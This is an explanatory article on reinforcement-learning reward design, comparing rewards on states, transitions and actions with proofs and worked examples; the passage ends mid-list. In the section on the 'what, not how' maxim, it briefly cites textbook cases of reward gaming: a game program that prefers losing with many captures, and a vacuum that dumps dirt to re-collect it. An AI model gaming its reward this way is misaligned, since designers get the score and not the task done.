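# Action-Dependent Rewards: Specifying How a Task Is Done as Well as Its Outcome

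## Rewards in reinforcement learning, and the difference between outcome and manner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which decisions earn it the most of a numerical signal, called the reward. Everything outside the agent's direct control is its environment. The designer specifies the task by writing a rule that assigns rewards to events, rather than by telling the agent what to do at each moment. With enough practice and a good enough learning method, the agent does whatever maximizes its total reward.

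Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building and earns reward when a parcel reaches the right desk. If it delivers a parcel on time but rams a door on the way and nearly drains its battery, it still earns full reward, even though the building's owner would object to how it made the trip. The designer could penalize the results the owner minds, such as a dented door or an empty battery, or penalize the ramming itself. These penalties are mathematically different. They often have the same effect, but in some cases only the penalty on ramming works.

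### The delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes the situation at one moment. The robot example needs only three states: before the door, past the door, and at the desk. An action is something the agent can choose to do in a state. Before the door, the robot can turn the handle or ram the door, and past the door it can only drive on. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. Here, turning the handle and ramming the door both get the robot past the door with probability 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects the future.

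The designer chooses all of this, including what counts as an action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, allow actions as small as setting the voltage on a motor and as large as deciding whether to have lunch. The choice matters when rewarding actions, because if the delivery robot's actions are motor voltages, "ram the door" is a pattern spread over many actions rather than a single one.

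A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return is the sum of the rewards over time with that discount applied:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward received now. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

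The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s, whatever the policy recommends there, and follows the policy afterwards. The one follows from the other:

Q(s,a) = the sum over all s' of P(s'|s,a) × [reward for the step + γV(s')]

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state by always picking an action with the largest Q, where Q is computed for the optimal policy itself.

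In the robot example, let the reward be 10 for the step that reaches the desk and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. Past the door, the robot is one step from the desk, so V(past the door) = 10. Before the door, turning the handle and ramming the door both give a reward of 0 and lead to that same state, so Q(before, handle) = Q(before, ram) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both policies are therefore optimal, and which one a learning algorithm settles on can depend on chance during training. If the designer adds a penalty of 4 for ramming, Q(before, ram) falls to −4 + 9 = 5 while Q(before, handle) stays at 9, so only turning the handle is optimal.

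### Four forms of reward

That penalty of 4 is attached to an action, but rewards can also be attached to other things. Researchers write rewards in four ways.

- A state reward, R(s), depends only on the state the agent is in. The designer can pay the robot for being at the desk, or charge it for every moment it spends blocking a fire exit. How it came to be there makes no difference to the number.
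- A state-pair reward, R(s,s'), depends on the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches. This covers change and progress. Sutton and Barto mention walking robots whose reward on each step is proportional to their forward motion, which a designer can work out from two successive positions.
- An action-dependent reward, R(s,a), depends on the state and on what the agent does there. The designer can charge for ramming, or for a large motor command. The charge is the same whether the door flies open or holds.
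- A full transition reward, R(s,a,s'), depends on the state, the action and the state that follows, so the designer can charge one amount for a ram that opens the door and another for a ram that fails.

Researchers move freely between these forms. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the reward depend on states, state-action pairs or state-action-state triples, and excludes only rewards that depend on the longer history. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses the state-action-state form throughout.

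An example in Sutton and Barto shows why a reward may need to depend on the action as well as the states before and after it. A robot collects empty cans, and its state is just its battery level, high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can go home and recharge, which takes it from low to high for a reward of 0. If it keeps searching instead and the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue and recharge it. This also takes it from low to high, but the reward is −3. Because the two cases have the same start and end states but different rewards, a reward that depends only on those states could not reproduce them.

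The −3 penalizes a result rather than the manner of acting: the robot ran out of power in a corridor and a person had to fetch it. The two-state description has no state for this, so the −3 is attached to the action. A designer could add a third state, "stranded", and attach the −3 to that instead. The delivery robot's owner also objects to a result when the battery drains, and the state can represent it by including the charge level. The state could include a dent in the door too. Some owners would also want to stop ramming that leaves no mark, which these additions don't cover, such as when the robot hits a sturdy door and the noise startles everyone in the corridor.

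### The maxim: what, not how

The usual advice to designers seems to go against the owner here. Sutton and Barto write that a designer uses the reward signal to tell the robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a designer should reward a chess program only for winning, even though taking the opponent's pieces and controlling the centre of the board are good ways to win. Otherwise the program might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game.

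Suppose a game-playing program receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.2 for each piece it captures. A quick win with one capture earns 1.2, while a loss after twelve captures earns 1.4. Given a choice between these two games, a program that maximizes its reward will choose the loss.

Russell and Norvig give nearly the same rule in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, using the example of a vacuum cleaner. If the designer scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift, it can maximize its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Scoring it for each clean square at each moment removes this incentive, because the score then measures how clean the floor is rather than an activity that normally goes with a clean floor.

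Knox and colleagues shorten the rule to specifying how to measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, and add that a designer should justify any exception. This is still the standard advice, though designers do not generally follow it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) quotes both versions of the rule approvingly, then reports that rewards for particular manoeuvres stay in use because they help.

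Yet both textbooks seem to break the rule close to where they state it. On the page before the maxim, Sutton and Barto suggest giving the can-collecting robot negative rewards when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. A little earlier, they describe a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, with a small penalty on each step for jerky motion. The object ends up in the same place whether or not the motion is smooth, so the penalty applies only to how the arm moves. Russell and Norvig allow a penalty for electricity and noise in the sentence before their rule, although their chapter defines a performance measure as a score on sequences of environment states. Electricity use fits that definition only if the state includes something like a meter reading.

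The examples in these books don't contradict their rule, because the rule is narrower than its wording suggests. Sutton and Barto first give the advice in a sentence about *prior knowledge*, which says that the reward is not the place to teach the agent how to get what the designer wants. Rewarding a chess agent for captures breaks this rule because it passes on the designer's belief about how games are won. But a designer who penalizes a robot arm for jerky motion wants smooth motion as part of the task. Read this way, the rule also allows a penalty for ramming doors if the owner of the building simply doesn't want it done.

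Formal work on goals also allows a goal to depend on how the agent acts. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that anything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They note that when a designer holds the goal on the agent's behalf, the designer's observations may include the agent's actions. Abel and colleagues study three kinds of task, one of which is an ordering of trajectories made of states and actions. They introduce it as a way to include the details of how the agent satisfies a goal.

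Other work, such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), starts from outcomes alone. There, the designer's true reward function ranks outcomes, and the environment determines how likely each outcome is under a given policy. Whether this leaves out manner depends on how much an outcome includes. An outcome defined as the parcel's location at five o'clock omits the ramming, while one defined as a complete record of the afternoon includes it, even though everyone's wishes are the same in both cases. It is therefore more useful to ask why the designer wants a term for quiet doors in the reward than to argue about whether quiet doors are "really" an outcome.

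### Requirements and hints

A requirement on manner specifies how the agent should carry out the task, and the designer cares about it for its own sake. A hint is a reward term that the designer adds only to speed up learning, and it should not change which behaviour is best. Abel and colleagues make a similar distinction, which they credit to earlier work by Sorg, between reward that defines the task and reward that serves as "bread crumbs" for learning it.

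A penalty on an action can express how the designer wants the task done, or only a guess about what will produce the best outcome, and the reward function can look the same either way. Suppose two designers both write −4 for ramming doors. One does it because people work in the building and dislike having their doors rammed. The other cares only about fast deliveries and guesses that ramming will slow the robot down. A robot trained on either reward function will learn the same thing. But if somebody shows that ramming with a padded bumper is quicker and harms nobody's schedule, the second designer will be pleased and want to delete the term, while the first will want to keep it. A designer unsure which kind a term is can ask whether it would be good news if the agent found a way to do better on everything else by ignoring that term.

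What counts as a fault in a reward term depends on whether the term is a requirement or a hint. A requirement should change the best policy whenever that policy would otherwise violate it, so a penalty on ramming is too small if ramming remains optimal. A hint should not change which policy is best.

Knox and colleagues make the same distinction for self-driving cars, separating attributes that belong to the true measure of a drive from "shaping" rewards that encourage generally sensible behaviour. Fuel cost belongs to the true measure. A penalty for changing lanes, which they found in one published reward function, does not, because a lane change isn't bad in itself and is sometimes the safe choice. A fuel penalty could also do harm by discouraging a burst of acceleration that would avoid a crash, but they argue that with the right weights, the penalty for the crash far outweighs the one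 for fuel, and any trade between true attributes improves the drive as a whole. With a shaping reward such as a lane-keeping bonus, the car can raise its score by giving up safety, even though this makes the drive worse.

Their list of attributes that might belong to the true measure includes collisions, travel time, vehicle wear, passenger experience and obeying the law. Obeying the law is largely a requirement on manner. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction breaks the law, even though it reaches the same place in the same condition, a little sooner. So even a paper that holds designers strictly to outcomes includes some aspects of manner among the things worth measuring. The paper acknowledges that sorting other people's reward terms into the two kinds is partly subjective when nobody has written down the true objective, as is usual in driving.

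Knowing that a reward term expresses a requirement does not settle what form the term should take. With the three states above, a short proof shows that neither a state reward nor a state-pair reward can separate the handle from the ram, but a designer who can put more into the state may not need a reward on actions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a reward on actions can enforce any choice of permitted actions in each state. If permitted actions get 0 and all others get −1, the optimal policies are exactly those that take only permitted actions. The same construction can enforce a mistaken procedure, and research on driving and other tasks has many examples of designers who were wrong about the right procedure. It therefore matters which requirements need a reward on actions, from the effort of a motor to a command that a software agent must never run, and whether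 a designer can offer advice without changing which behaviour is best.

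## What rewards on states, transitions and actions can each express

The penalty of 4 for ramming worked because it made turning the handle the delivery robot's only optimal choice in front of the door. Designers sometimes want something looser or stricter than a single optimal choice, and whether a form of reward is good enough depends on what they want.

### Three meanings of "express"

The simplest kind of task is a single policy. A reward expresses it if that policy is optimal and no other policy is.

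If any of several policies would do, a designer can specify a set of acceptable policies instead of a single one. Abel and colleagues define this in two ways. The strict version requires that the acceptable policies, and no others, be optimal. The looser version lets acceptable policies earn different amounts of reward, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy.

Suppose the robot passes two doors, one step apart, and the owner will accept one ram but not two. No reward achieves this on the strict reading. If "handle, then ram" is optimal, then ramming is an optimal action at the second door. If "ram, then handle" is also optimal, then ramming is an optimal action at the first door, so ramming both doors is optimal too. The loose reading is easy to satisfy with a penalty of 1 per ram. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 for no rams, −1 for ramming only the first door, −0.9 for ramming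 only the second, and −1.9 for ramming both, so the unacceptable policy ranks last.

The most demanding kind of task is a ranking of all policies from best to worst, which their returns must match. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* prefers this definition because learning algorithms seldom find the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must correctly order the imperfect policies they do find. The same paper calls the single-policy question rather trivial, since a reward on actions can always make a chosen policy optimal, but the question is not trivial for rewards on states.

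The proofs below assume one fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Abel and colleagues compare policies by their value from one start state rather than from every state. This creates some uninteresting failures, where no reward can express a preference between two policies because they differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

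### Why the handle and the ram always tie

Under a state reward, the action value from the previous section becomes

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s')

where Σ stands for the sum over all next states s'. The action appears on the right-hand side only inside the transition probabilities. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, their Q values are therefore equal.

Turning the handle and ramming the door both put the robot past the door with certainty, so

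Q(before, handle) = R(before) + γV(past) = Q(before, ram).

Whatever rewards the designer assigns to the three states, the two actions remain tied. The equation holds for the values of any policy, so switching from the handle to the ram never changes a policy's expected return. Rewards on states therefore cannot express any of the three kinds of task, because they cannot make either action the only optimal one, make one acceptable and the other unacceptable, or rank one above the other.

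A state-pair reward doesn't help. Here

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a)[R(s,s') + γV(s')]

and again the action appears only in the probabilities. The designer can charge for the step from "before the door" to "past the door", but the robot makes that step either way.

### Exactly which policies a state reward can single out

State rewards also fail in some cases where the actions have different effects. Call Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') the expected next value of action a. A policy π is the only optimal policy under some state reward if and only if somebody can assign a number V(s) to each state such that

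Σ P(s'|s,π(s))V(s') > Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s')

for every state s and every action a other than π(s). In words, the policy's own action must have a strictly higher expected next value than every alternative, in every state, with one set of numbers for all of them.

For one direction of the proof, let π be the only optimal policy under some R(s), and let V be its value function. In each state s, every other action must have a lower Q-value than π(s), since otherwise switching to that action would give a second optimal policy. Both Q-values include R(s), so subtracting it and dividing by γ gives the inequality above.

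For the other direction, start from numbers V that satisfy the inequality and define the reward as

R(s) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s))V(s').

Rearranging this shows that V(s) equals the reward in s plus γ times the expected next value under π. When γ is below 1, only the value function of π satisfies that equation, so V is the value function of π under this reward. Q(s,π(s)) therefore exceeds Q(s,a) by γ times the gap in expected next value, which is positive by assumption. Every departure from π lowers the expected return, so π is the only optimal policy.

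The construction gives an actual reward. Suppose the robot can go forward or wait, both before the door and past it, and stays at the desk once it arrives. To make "always go forward" the only optimal policy, choose rising values, say 0 before the door, 1 past it and 2 at the desk. With γ = 0.9 the formula gives

- R(before) = 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9
- R(past) = 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8
- R(desk) = 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2

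Waiting one step before the door and then going forward earns −0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.9, while going forward at once earns 0. The same approach can't express "turn the handle, don't ram", because both actions lead to the same state, past the door, and preferring one would require V(past) > V(past), which is impossible.

The inequality doesn't contain the discount factor γ. If a state reward can single out a policy at one value of γ, a different state reward can do so at any other value. So if no state reward can single out the policy a designer wants, raising γ won't help.

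The condition closely resembles a result in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. In the key step, which Oh sets out in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, R(s) cancels because the actions being compared are taken in the same state. This leaves the inequality above, with "at least as high" in place of "strictly higher". Every policy satisfies this weaker version when V is 0 everywhere, which corresponds to a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward, turning the handle is optimal, but so is every other action, so a designer needs the strict version.

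### Two rooms and two exits

In the door example the two actions had the same effect. State rewards can fail even when every action leads somewhere different.

Suppose a building has two rooms, A and B, and each has one exit to staircase X and another to staircase Y. The evacuation plan sends everyone in A to X and everyone in B to Y, so that neither staircase gets crowded. A robot that guides people out should follow the plan, and its task ends at the staircase. By the condition above, a state reward makes X the only optimal exit from A only if V(X) > V(Y), and Y the only optimal exit from B only if V(Y) > V(X), so no state reward can do both.

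Setting V(X) = V(Y) makes the planned exits optimal, but it makes every other choice of exits optimal too. The loose reading doesn't help either. If the robot starts in each room half the time, the plan earns on average

½[R(A) + γV(X)] + ½[R(B) + γV(Y)]

and the exact reverse of the plan, which sends A to Y and B to X, earns the same sum with the terms in a different order. No state reward can tell the plan from its opposite. Some authors pay a state reward on arrival, as R(s'), and they meet the same obstacle, because the payment for reaching X is the same from either room.

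A state-pair reward solves the problem at once. Pay 1 for the step from A to X, 1 for the step from B to Y, and 0 for the other two steps. The planned exit is then worth 1 in each room and the other exit 0. (The designer could also split each staircase into two states, "reached from A" and "reached from B", which is a simple case of state augmentation.)

State-pair rewards also fail in cases unlike the door example. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a drug and two patients, and wants its software agent to draw lots rather than choose either patient directly. Drawing lots has different next-state probabilities from the other two actions, so the actions don't automatically tie in value. But under a state-pair reward, the value of drawing lots is the average of the values of the other two actions, so it can't be higher than both. A reward on actions can express the clinic's preference by giving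 1 for drawing lots and 0 for the other actions.

In general, a state-pair reward can single out a policy if and only if, in every state, the next-state probabilities of the policy's action are not a weighted average of those of the other actions. If they are in some state, the argument about the clinic applies. If they aren't in any state, then for each state s we can choose the values R(s,s') so that the policy's action has an expected reward of 0 and every other action has an expected reward below 0. The policy then earns 0, and any departure from it earns less.

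### Rewards on actions and the order of the four forms

With rewards on actions there is no condition left to satisfy. For any policy π that picks one action per state, choose any numbers V(s) at all. Choose penalties c(s,a) that are 0 for the policy's own actions and positive for all others, and set

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a)V(s') − c(s,a).

Then V is the value function of π, and Q(s,a) = V(s) − c(s,a), so the value of every other action is below V(s) by exactly its penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general theorem that also covers problems with safety limits. Without such limits, the theorem implies that every reward on actions under which π is optimal has this form, once other actions are also allowed penalties of 0.

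A designer who uses a state reward gives up the ability to set the penalty for an action directly, as a reward on actions allows. The action's consequences determine the penalty instead. By the formula, it is γ times the difference in expected next value between the policy's action and the penalized one, so an action with the same consequences as the policy's action gets a penalty of 0.

The forms can now be put in order. A state reward is a state-pair reward that happens to ignore the second state, so state-pair rewards can do everything state rewards can, and the staircases show that they can do more. To turn a state-pair reward into a reward on actions, average it over the next states:

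r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a)R(s,s')

This leaves every policy's Q values unchanged, because Q depends on the reward only through that average. So rewards on actions can express everything that rewards on state pairs can, and the door example shows that they can express more.

The same averaging converts a full transition reward R(s,a,s') to a reward R(s,a), and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it this way. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1 for a ram that opens the door and 6 for a ram that fails, and rams succeed 80% of the time. The average penalty is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. A flat penalty of 2 for every ram gives every policy the same expected return as the original penalties. For expected return in one known environment, R(s) is strictly less expressive than R(s,s'), which is strictly less expressive than R(s,a), which is as expressive as R(s,a,s').

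Both qualifications matter. If somebody fits a stronger lock and half the rams fail, the average charge becomes 3.5, and the flat charge of 2 no longer matches the designer's intention. Averaging can also go badly wrong when the designer cares about something other than expected return.

### When the spread of returns matters

Ma and Yu (2016) use a small shop as an example in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*. The shop starts with empty shelves, has room for 2 units and trades for two periods. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each unit sells for 8, and each unit left over at the end is worth 1. Customers want 0, 1 or 2 units in each period, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

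If the shop orders 2 units at the start, it pays 8 and takes in 0, 8 or 16. The reward for the period is −8, 0 or 8, depending on the next state, which is the number of units left. Averaging over next states replaces this with a reward of 0 every time. Each policy's expected total reward stays the same, so the optimal policy does too.

Now suppose the owner cares only about the chance of making at least 9 in total, perhaps to pay the rent. With the real rewards, the best achievable chance is 0.3125, which is the sum of the chances of two outcomes. In one, the shop sells both units in the first period, restocks, and sells at least one more (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875). In the other, it sells one unit, orders another, and sells both in the second period (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125).

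With the averaged rewards, the best chance of reaching 9 appears to be 0.1875. The averaged reward for starting a period with 2 units and ordering nothing is 8, whatever the shop actually sells. On these figures, the shop reaches 9 only if it sells nothing in the first period and has at least one unit left at the end of the second. This is absurd, because the shop has then sold at most one unit in two periods and its real total is 1 or −6. Anyone who cares about the distribution of returns should therefore keep the full transition reward.

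*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that, except in trivial cases, no reward function can make an agent cautious about risk in the way economists usually model it when γ is at least 0.5. The paper gives the example of a reliable 5 against a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing. Many people would want the agent to take the 5, even though the gamble has the higher expectation, 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a function such as the logarithm to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. The logarithm keeps totals in the same order, but if two rewards put all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, the return from one must be the return from the other, rescaled and shifted. Taking the logarithm does more than rescale and shift, so no reward can have the resulting values as its return.

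The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including ones that the environment makes impossible. If the environment is a tree, so that each state reveals the history before it, a cautious version of the reward can exist. The designer would need to know the environment in detail to write that reward, and it would stop working in a different environment.

### What no reward on actions can express

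A reward on actions can single out any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but it cannot always express a task for which the designer accepts several policies.

A reward on actions can easily express a set of policies defined by which actions are permitted in each state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. A policy that takes only permitted actions then earns exactly 0, the maximum, and a policy that takes any other action in some state earns less than 0 from that state. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

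*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* also proves the converse, that the set of optimal policies always has this form: a list of approved actions for each state, with every combination allowed. Because all optimal policies share the same Q values, an action that is optimal in a state is optimal there regardless of what the agent does elsewhere. So a designer can't make approval of an action in one state depend on the choice in another.

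If a robot's state is its position on a grid, no reward on states, transitions or actions can express the task "always move in the same direction." The designer accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. But any reward that makes all four optimal makes every direction optimal in every cell. On a nine-cell grid, all 4⁹ = 262,144 policies would then be optimal, and nearly all of them mix directions.

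The loose reading fails here too. As Abel and colleagues observe in one of their proofs, any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. If "always left" weren't optimal, some policy that differs from it in one cell would earn more, and that policy is unacceptable. So "always left" has to be optimal, as do the other three, which again makes all 262,144 policies optimal.

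A smaller example is what Abel and colleagues call the XOR task, after the logical operation "exactly one of the two". There are two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. A robot that has to paint two rooms in different colours faces this task, if red and blue are the only paints, the owner doesn't mind which room gets which, and the robot's state records only which room it is in. Let the rewards be p for red and q for blue in the first room, and u for red and w for blue in the second. The returns are

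- red, blue: p + γw
- blue, red: q + γu
- red, red: p + γu
- blue, blue: q + γw

Together, the two acceptable policies earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues report that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't make the task expressible either. Recording the colour of the first room in the state would make it expressible.

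Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the general rule behind this. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so a single reward with a minimum acceptable return divides the space with a flat boundary. Such a boundary can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no mixture of acceptable points coincides with a mixture of unacceptable ones. In the painting example, the point halfway between the two good policies is also halfway between the two bad ones, so no single reward can separate them. Miura shows that two rewards, each with its own limit, can pick out the XOR policies, which is one reason to consider constraints.

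A reward cannot require an agent to choose at random, for a similar reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. If the mixture is optimal, each of the three moves must be optimal by itself, so always playing rock is optimal too. The clinic avoids this problem only because "draw lots" is one of its agent's actions. If the agent itself had to choose between the two patients at random, no form of reward would make it do so.

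Rankings are even harder to express. In the painting example, the same sum rules out any ranking that puts both mixed colourings above both uniform ones. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the exact conditions that Bowling and colleagues found for when a reward can represent a preference over policies. The preference must obey the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires that putting the same event in front of two histories shrinks the difference between them by the factor γ. If an owner wants safety to take absolute priority over speed, that preference violates one of the standard axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which such preferences need a reward with two components.

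The 0 and −1 reward is also poor at ranking imperfect policies. It only counts forbidden actions, so ramming a door gets the same −1 as driving down the stairs. This doesn't matter for an agent that never does either, but for the half-trained robots that designers actually get, the reward can rank a destructive policy above a merely noisy one.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues give a three-step algorithm that takes a designer's set of acceptable policies and either finds a reward for it or shows that none exists.

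1. Compute the discounted visit counts of each acceptable policy, and of each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. They call this second group the fringe.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to earn the same amount, and every fringe policy to earn less by at least some margin ε. Since returns are weighted sums of the counts, these are all linear constraints.
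3. Use linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to make ε as large as possible. If the best ε is above 0, the solution is a suitable reward. Otherwise no suitable reward exists.

Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. A series of improvements that turns an unacceptable policy into an acceptable one must pass through the fringe, and the policy's value rises along the way. So if every fringe policy has a lower value than the acceptable policies, every other unacceptable policy does too.

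The running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes the list of acceptable policies, which the designer has to write and which is often long. Ten states with four actions each allow more than a million policies. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities and must be free to use any numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

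They used the algorithm to estimate how often no reward can express a task. Each test drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and recorded the fraction that a reward could express. The default environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and the default set contained two policies. They then varied six factors one at a time, including the number of states and actions, the size of the set and how much the acceptable policies differed.

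In nearly every case some of the sets were inexpressible. A reward existed more often on the loose reading than on the strict one, and less often for larger sets and for sets whose policies had less in common. The rule about lists of approved actions explains much of this. Four states and three actions give 81 policies that pick one action per state, and therefore 3,240 pairs of policies. If every policy visits every state, a reward can make exactly two policies optimal only when they differ in a single state, which is true of 324 pairs, or one in ten.

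These figures are weak evidence of how often real designers face the problem, because nobody picks acceptable policies at random. Tasks like "never ram a door" are already lists of approved actions. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to a few contrived puzzles, though Abel and colleagues warn that the particular trends may depend on the environments they chose.

In a second experiment, they trained an agent on a reward that the algorithm had produced. The environment was a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, and the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent steered at right angles to its route and waited for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 runs, the agent quickly learned one of these policies from the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the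 goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

Abel and colleagues attribute the fast learning to how much knowledge the acceptable set contains. Someone had to decide that steering sideways next to the fire was right before the algorithm could turn that decision into a reward.

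## How to tell whether a requirement needs a reward on actions

A designer usually starts with a requirement in words, such as "don't break anything" or "ask before you go in", and has to find a form of reward that can express it. The proofs above suggest a test in which an imaginary inspector has to decide at every step whether the robot has just violated the requirement. The inspector sees as little as possible at first, and the designer adds information until the inspector can decide.

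1. Can the inspector decide from the current state alone? Then the designer can use a state reward, R(s).
2. If not, would it help to see the previous state as well? Then a state-pair reward, R(s,s'), will work.
3. If not, is it enough to see the action and the state in which the agent takes it? Then the designer should use a reward on actions, R(s,a), or a full transition reward if the charge should also depend on what happens next.
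4. If the inspector still can't decide, the answer depends on something earlier. The designer has to add that information to the state and go through the questions again.

The test is sometimes stricter than a designer needs, because an action may leave a trace in the state only some of the time. Suppose the delivery robot can place a parcel on the desk or throw it there, and 20% of thrown parcels break. When a parcel lands intact, an inspector who sees only the states can't tell that the robot threw it. But a penalty of 20 for each broken parcel still gives throwing an average penalty of 0.2 × 20 = 4, while placing has none. If the designer objects to throwing only because parcels break, it is better to penalize breakage, since the average penalty for throwing then follows the risk of breakage. If people in the office don't want things thrown at their desks, the designer should penalize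 throwing itself.

The table applies the questions to eight requirements.

| Requirement | What the inspector needs to see | Form of reward | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase intact | Whether the vase is broken now | R(s), or R(s,s') to charge only once | The robot also pays if a visitor breaks the vase |
| Finish quickly | Whether the robot has arrived yet | R(s) | −1 for every step before arrival |
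| Save battery, with a charge meter in the state | The meter reading before and after | R(s,s') | Charge for any fall in the reading |
| Limit motor effort, with no meter | The motor command | R(s,a) | Pushing harder against a wall leaves the robot in the same place |
| Move smoothly | The present and previous commands | R(s,a), with the previous command in the state | The present command alone isn't enough |
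| Never run a certain command, even if it has no lasting effect | The command | R(s,a) | The state afterwards is the same either way |
| Ask permission first | The action, and whether the owner has agreed | R(s,a), with a note of permission in the state | If the state already includes the owner's reply, it needs no addition |
| Make no false statements | The statement and the relevant facts | R(s,a) | The same sentence can be true in one state and false in another |

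If the reward depends only on the state, a robot that breaks a vase is penalized on every later step. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 if the task goes on forever, but only to 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 if it ends two steps after the accident. A robot near the end of its shift would therefore have little reason to be careful. A single penalty of 9 for the step from "whole" to "broken" fixes this. It still doesn't distinguish a vase the robot knocked over from one a visitor knocked over, so a designer who wants to penalize the robot only for its own accidents may need to include the action in the reward.

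A reward on actions isn't enough to single out false statements if the state leaves out the relevant fact. For example, if the state doesn't include where the parcel is, none of the four forms of reward can penalize "the parcel is at the desk" only when it is false. A designer who wants to penalize lies but not honest mistakes also needs to know what information the agent had when it spoke.

The answers to the questions can differ even between penalties with similar formulas. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) adds three penalties to the rewards in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator. Here aₜ is the command at step t, vₜ is the list of joint velocities, and ‖x‖ is the size of x.

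- Effort: −‖aₜ‖
- Smoothness: −‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖
- Jerk: −‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖

The effort penalty depends only on the present command, while the smoothness penalty compares the present command with the previous one. The jerk penalty doesn't use the commands, so a state-pair reward can express it if the state includes the joint velocities, as it normally does for a robot arm. If the commands are motor torques, an arm holding a heavy box motionless gets a large effort penalty but no jerk penalty.

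### Requirements that depend on earlier actions

Smoothness and permission both depend on the past, so the designer has to add information about the past to the state, which is called state augmentation. This can make a task easy to express even when no reward on the original states, transitions or actions could express it. "Always move in the same direction" on the nine-cell grid is such a task. The designer can add the direction of the last move to the state, with a fifth value, "none yet", for the start, which gives 9 × 5 = 45 states. The reward is then 0 for the first move and for every move that repeats the last direction, and −1 for every change of direction. From its starting cell, the agent can now get the maximum of 0 in exactly four ways: by always going left, right, up or down.

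Robot designers do the same with motor commands. Reinforcement learning tends to produce jittery commands if these raise the score, and the resulting policies often fail on real machines. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), the usual remedy for legged robots trained in simulation is to penalize how fast the commands change. Designers can instead put a filter between the policy and the motors, but the robot then responds less well to disturbances.

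Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the last three commands to the state and compare three penalties:

- First order: λ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖²
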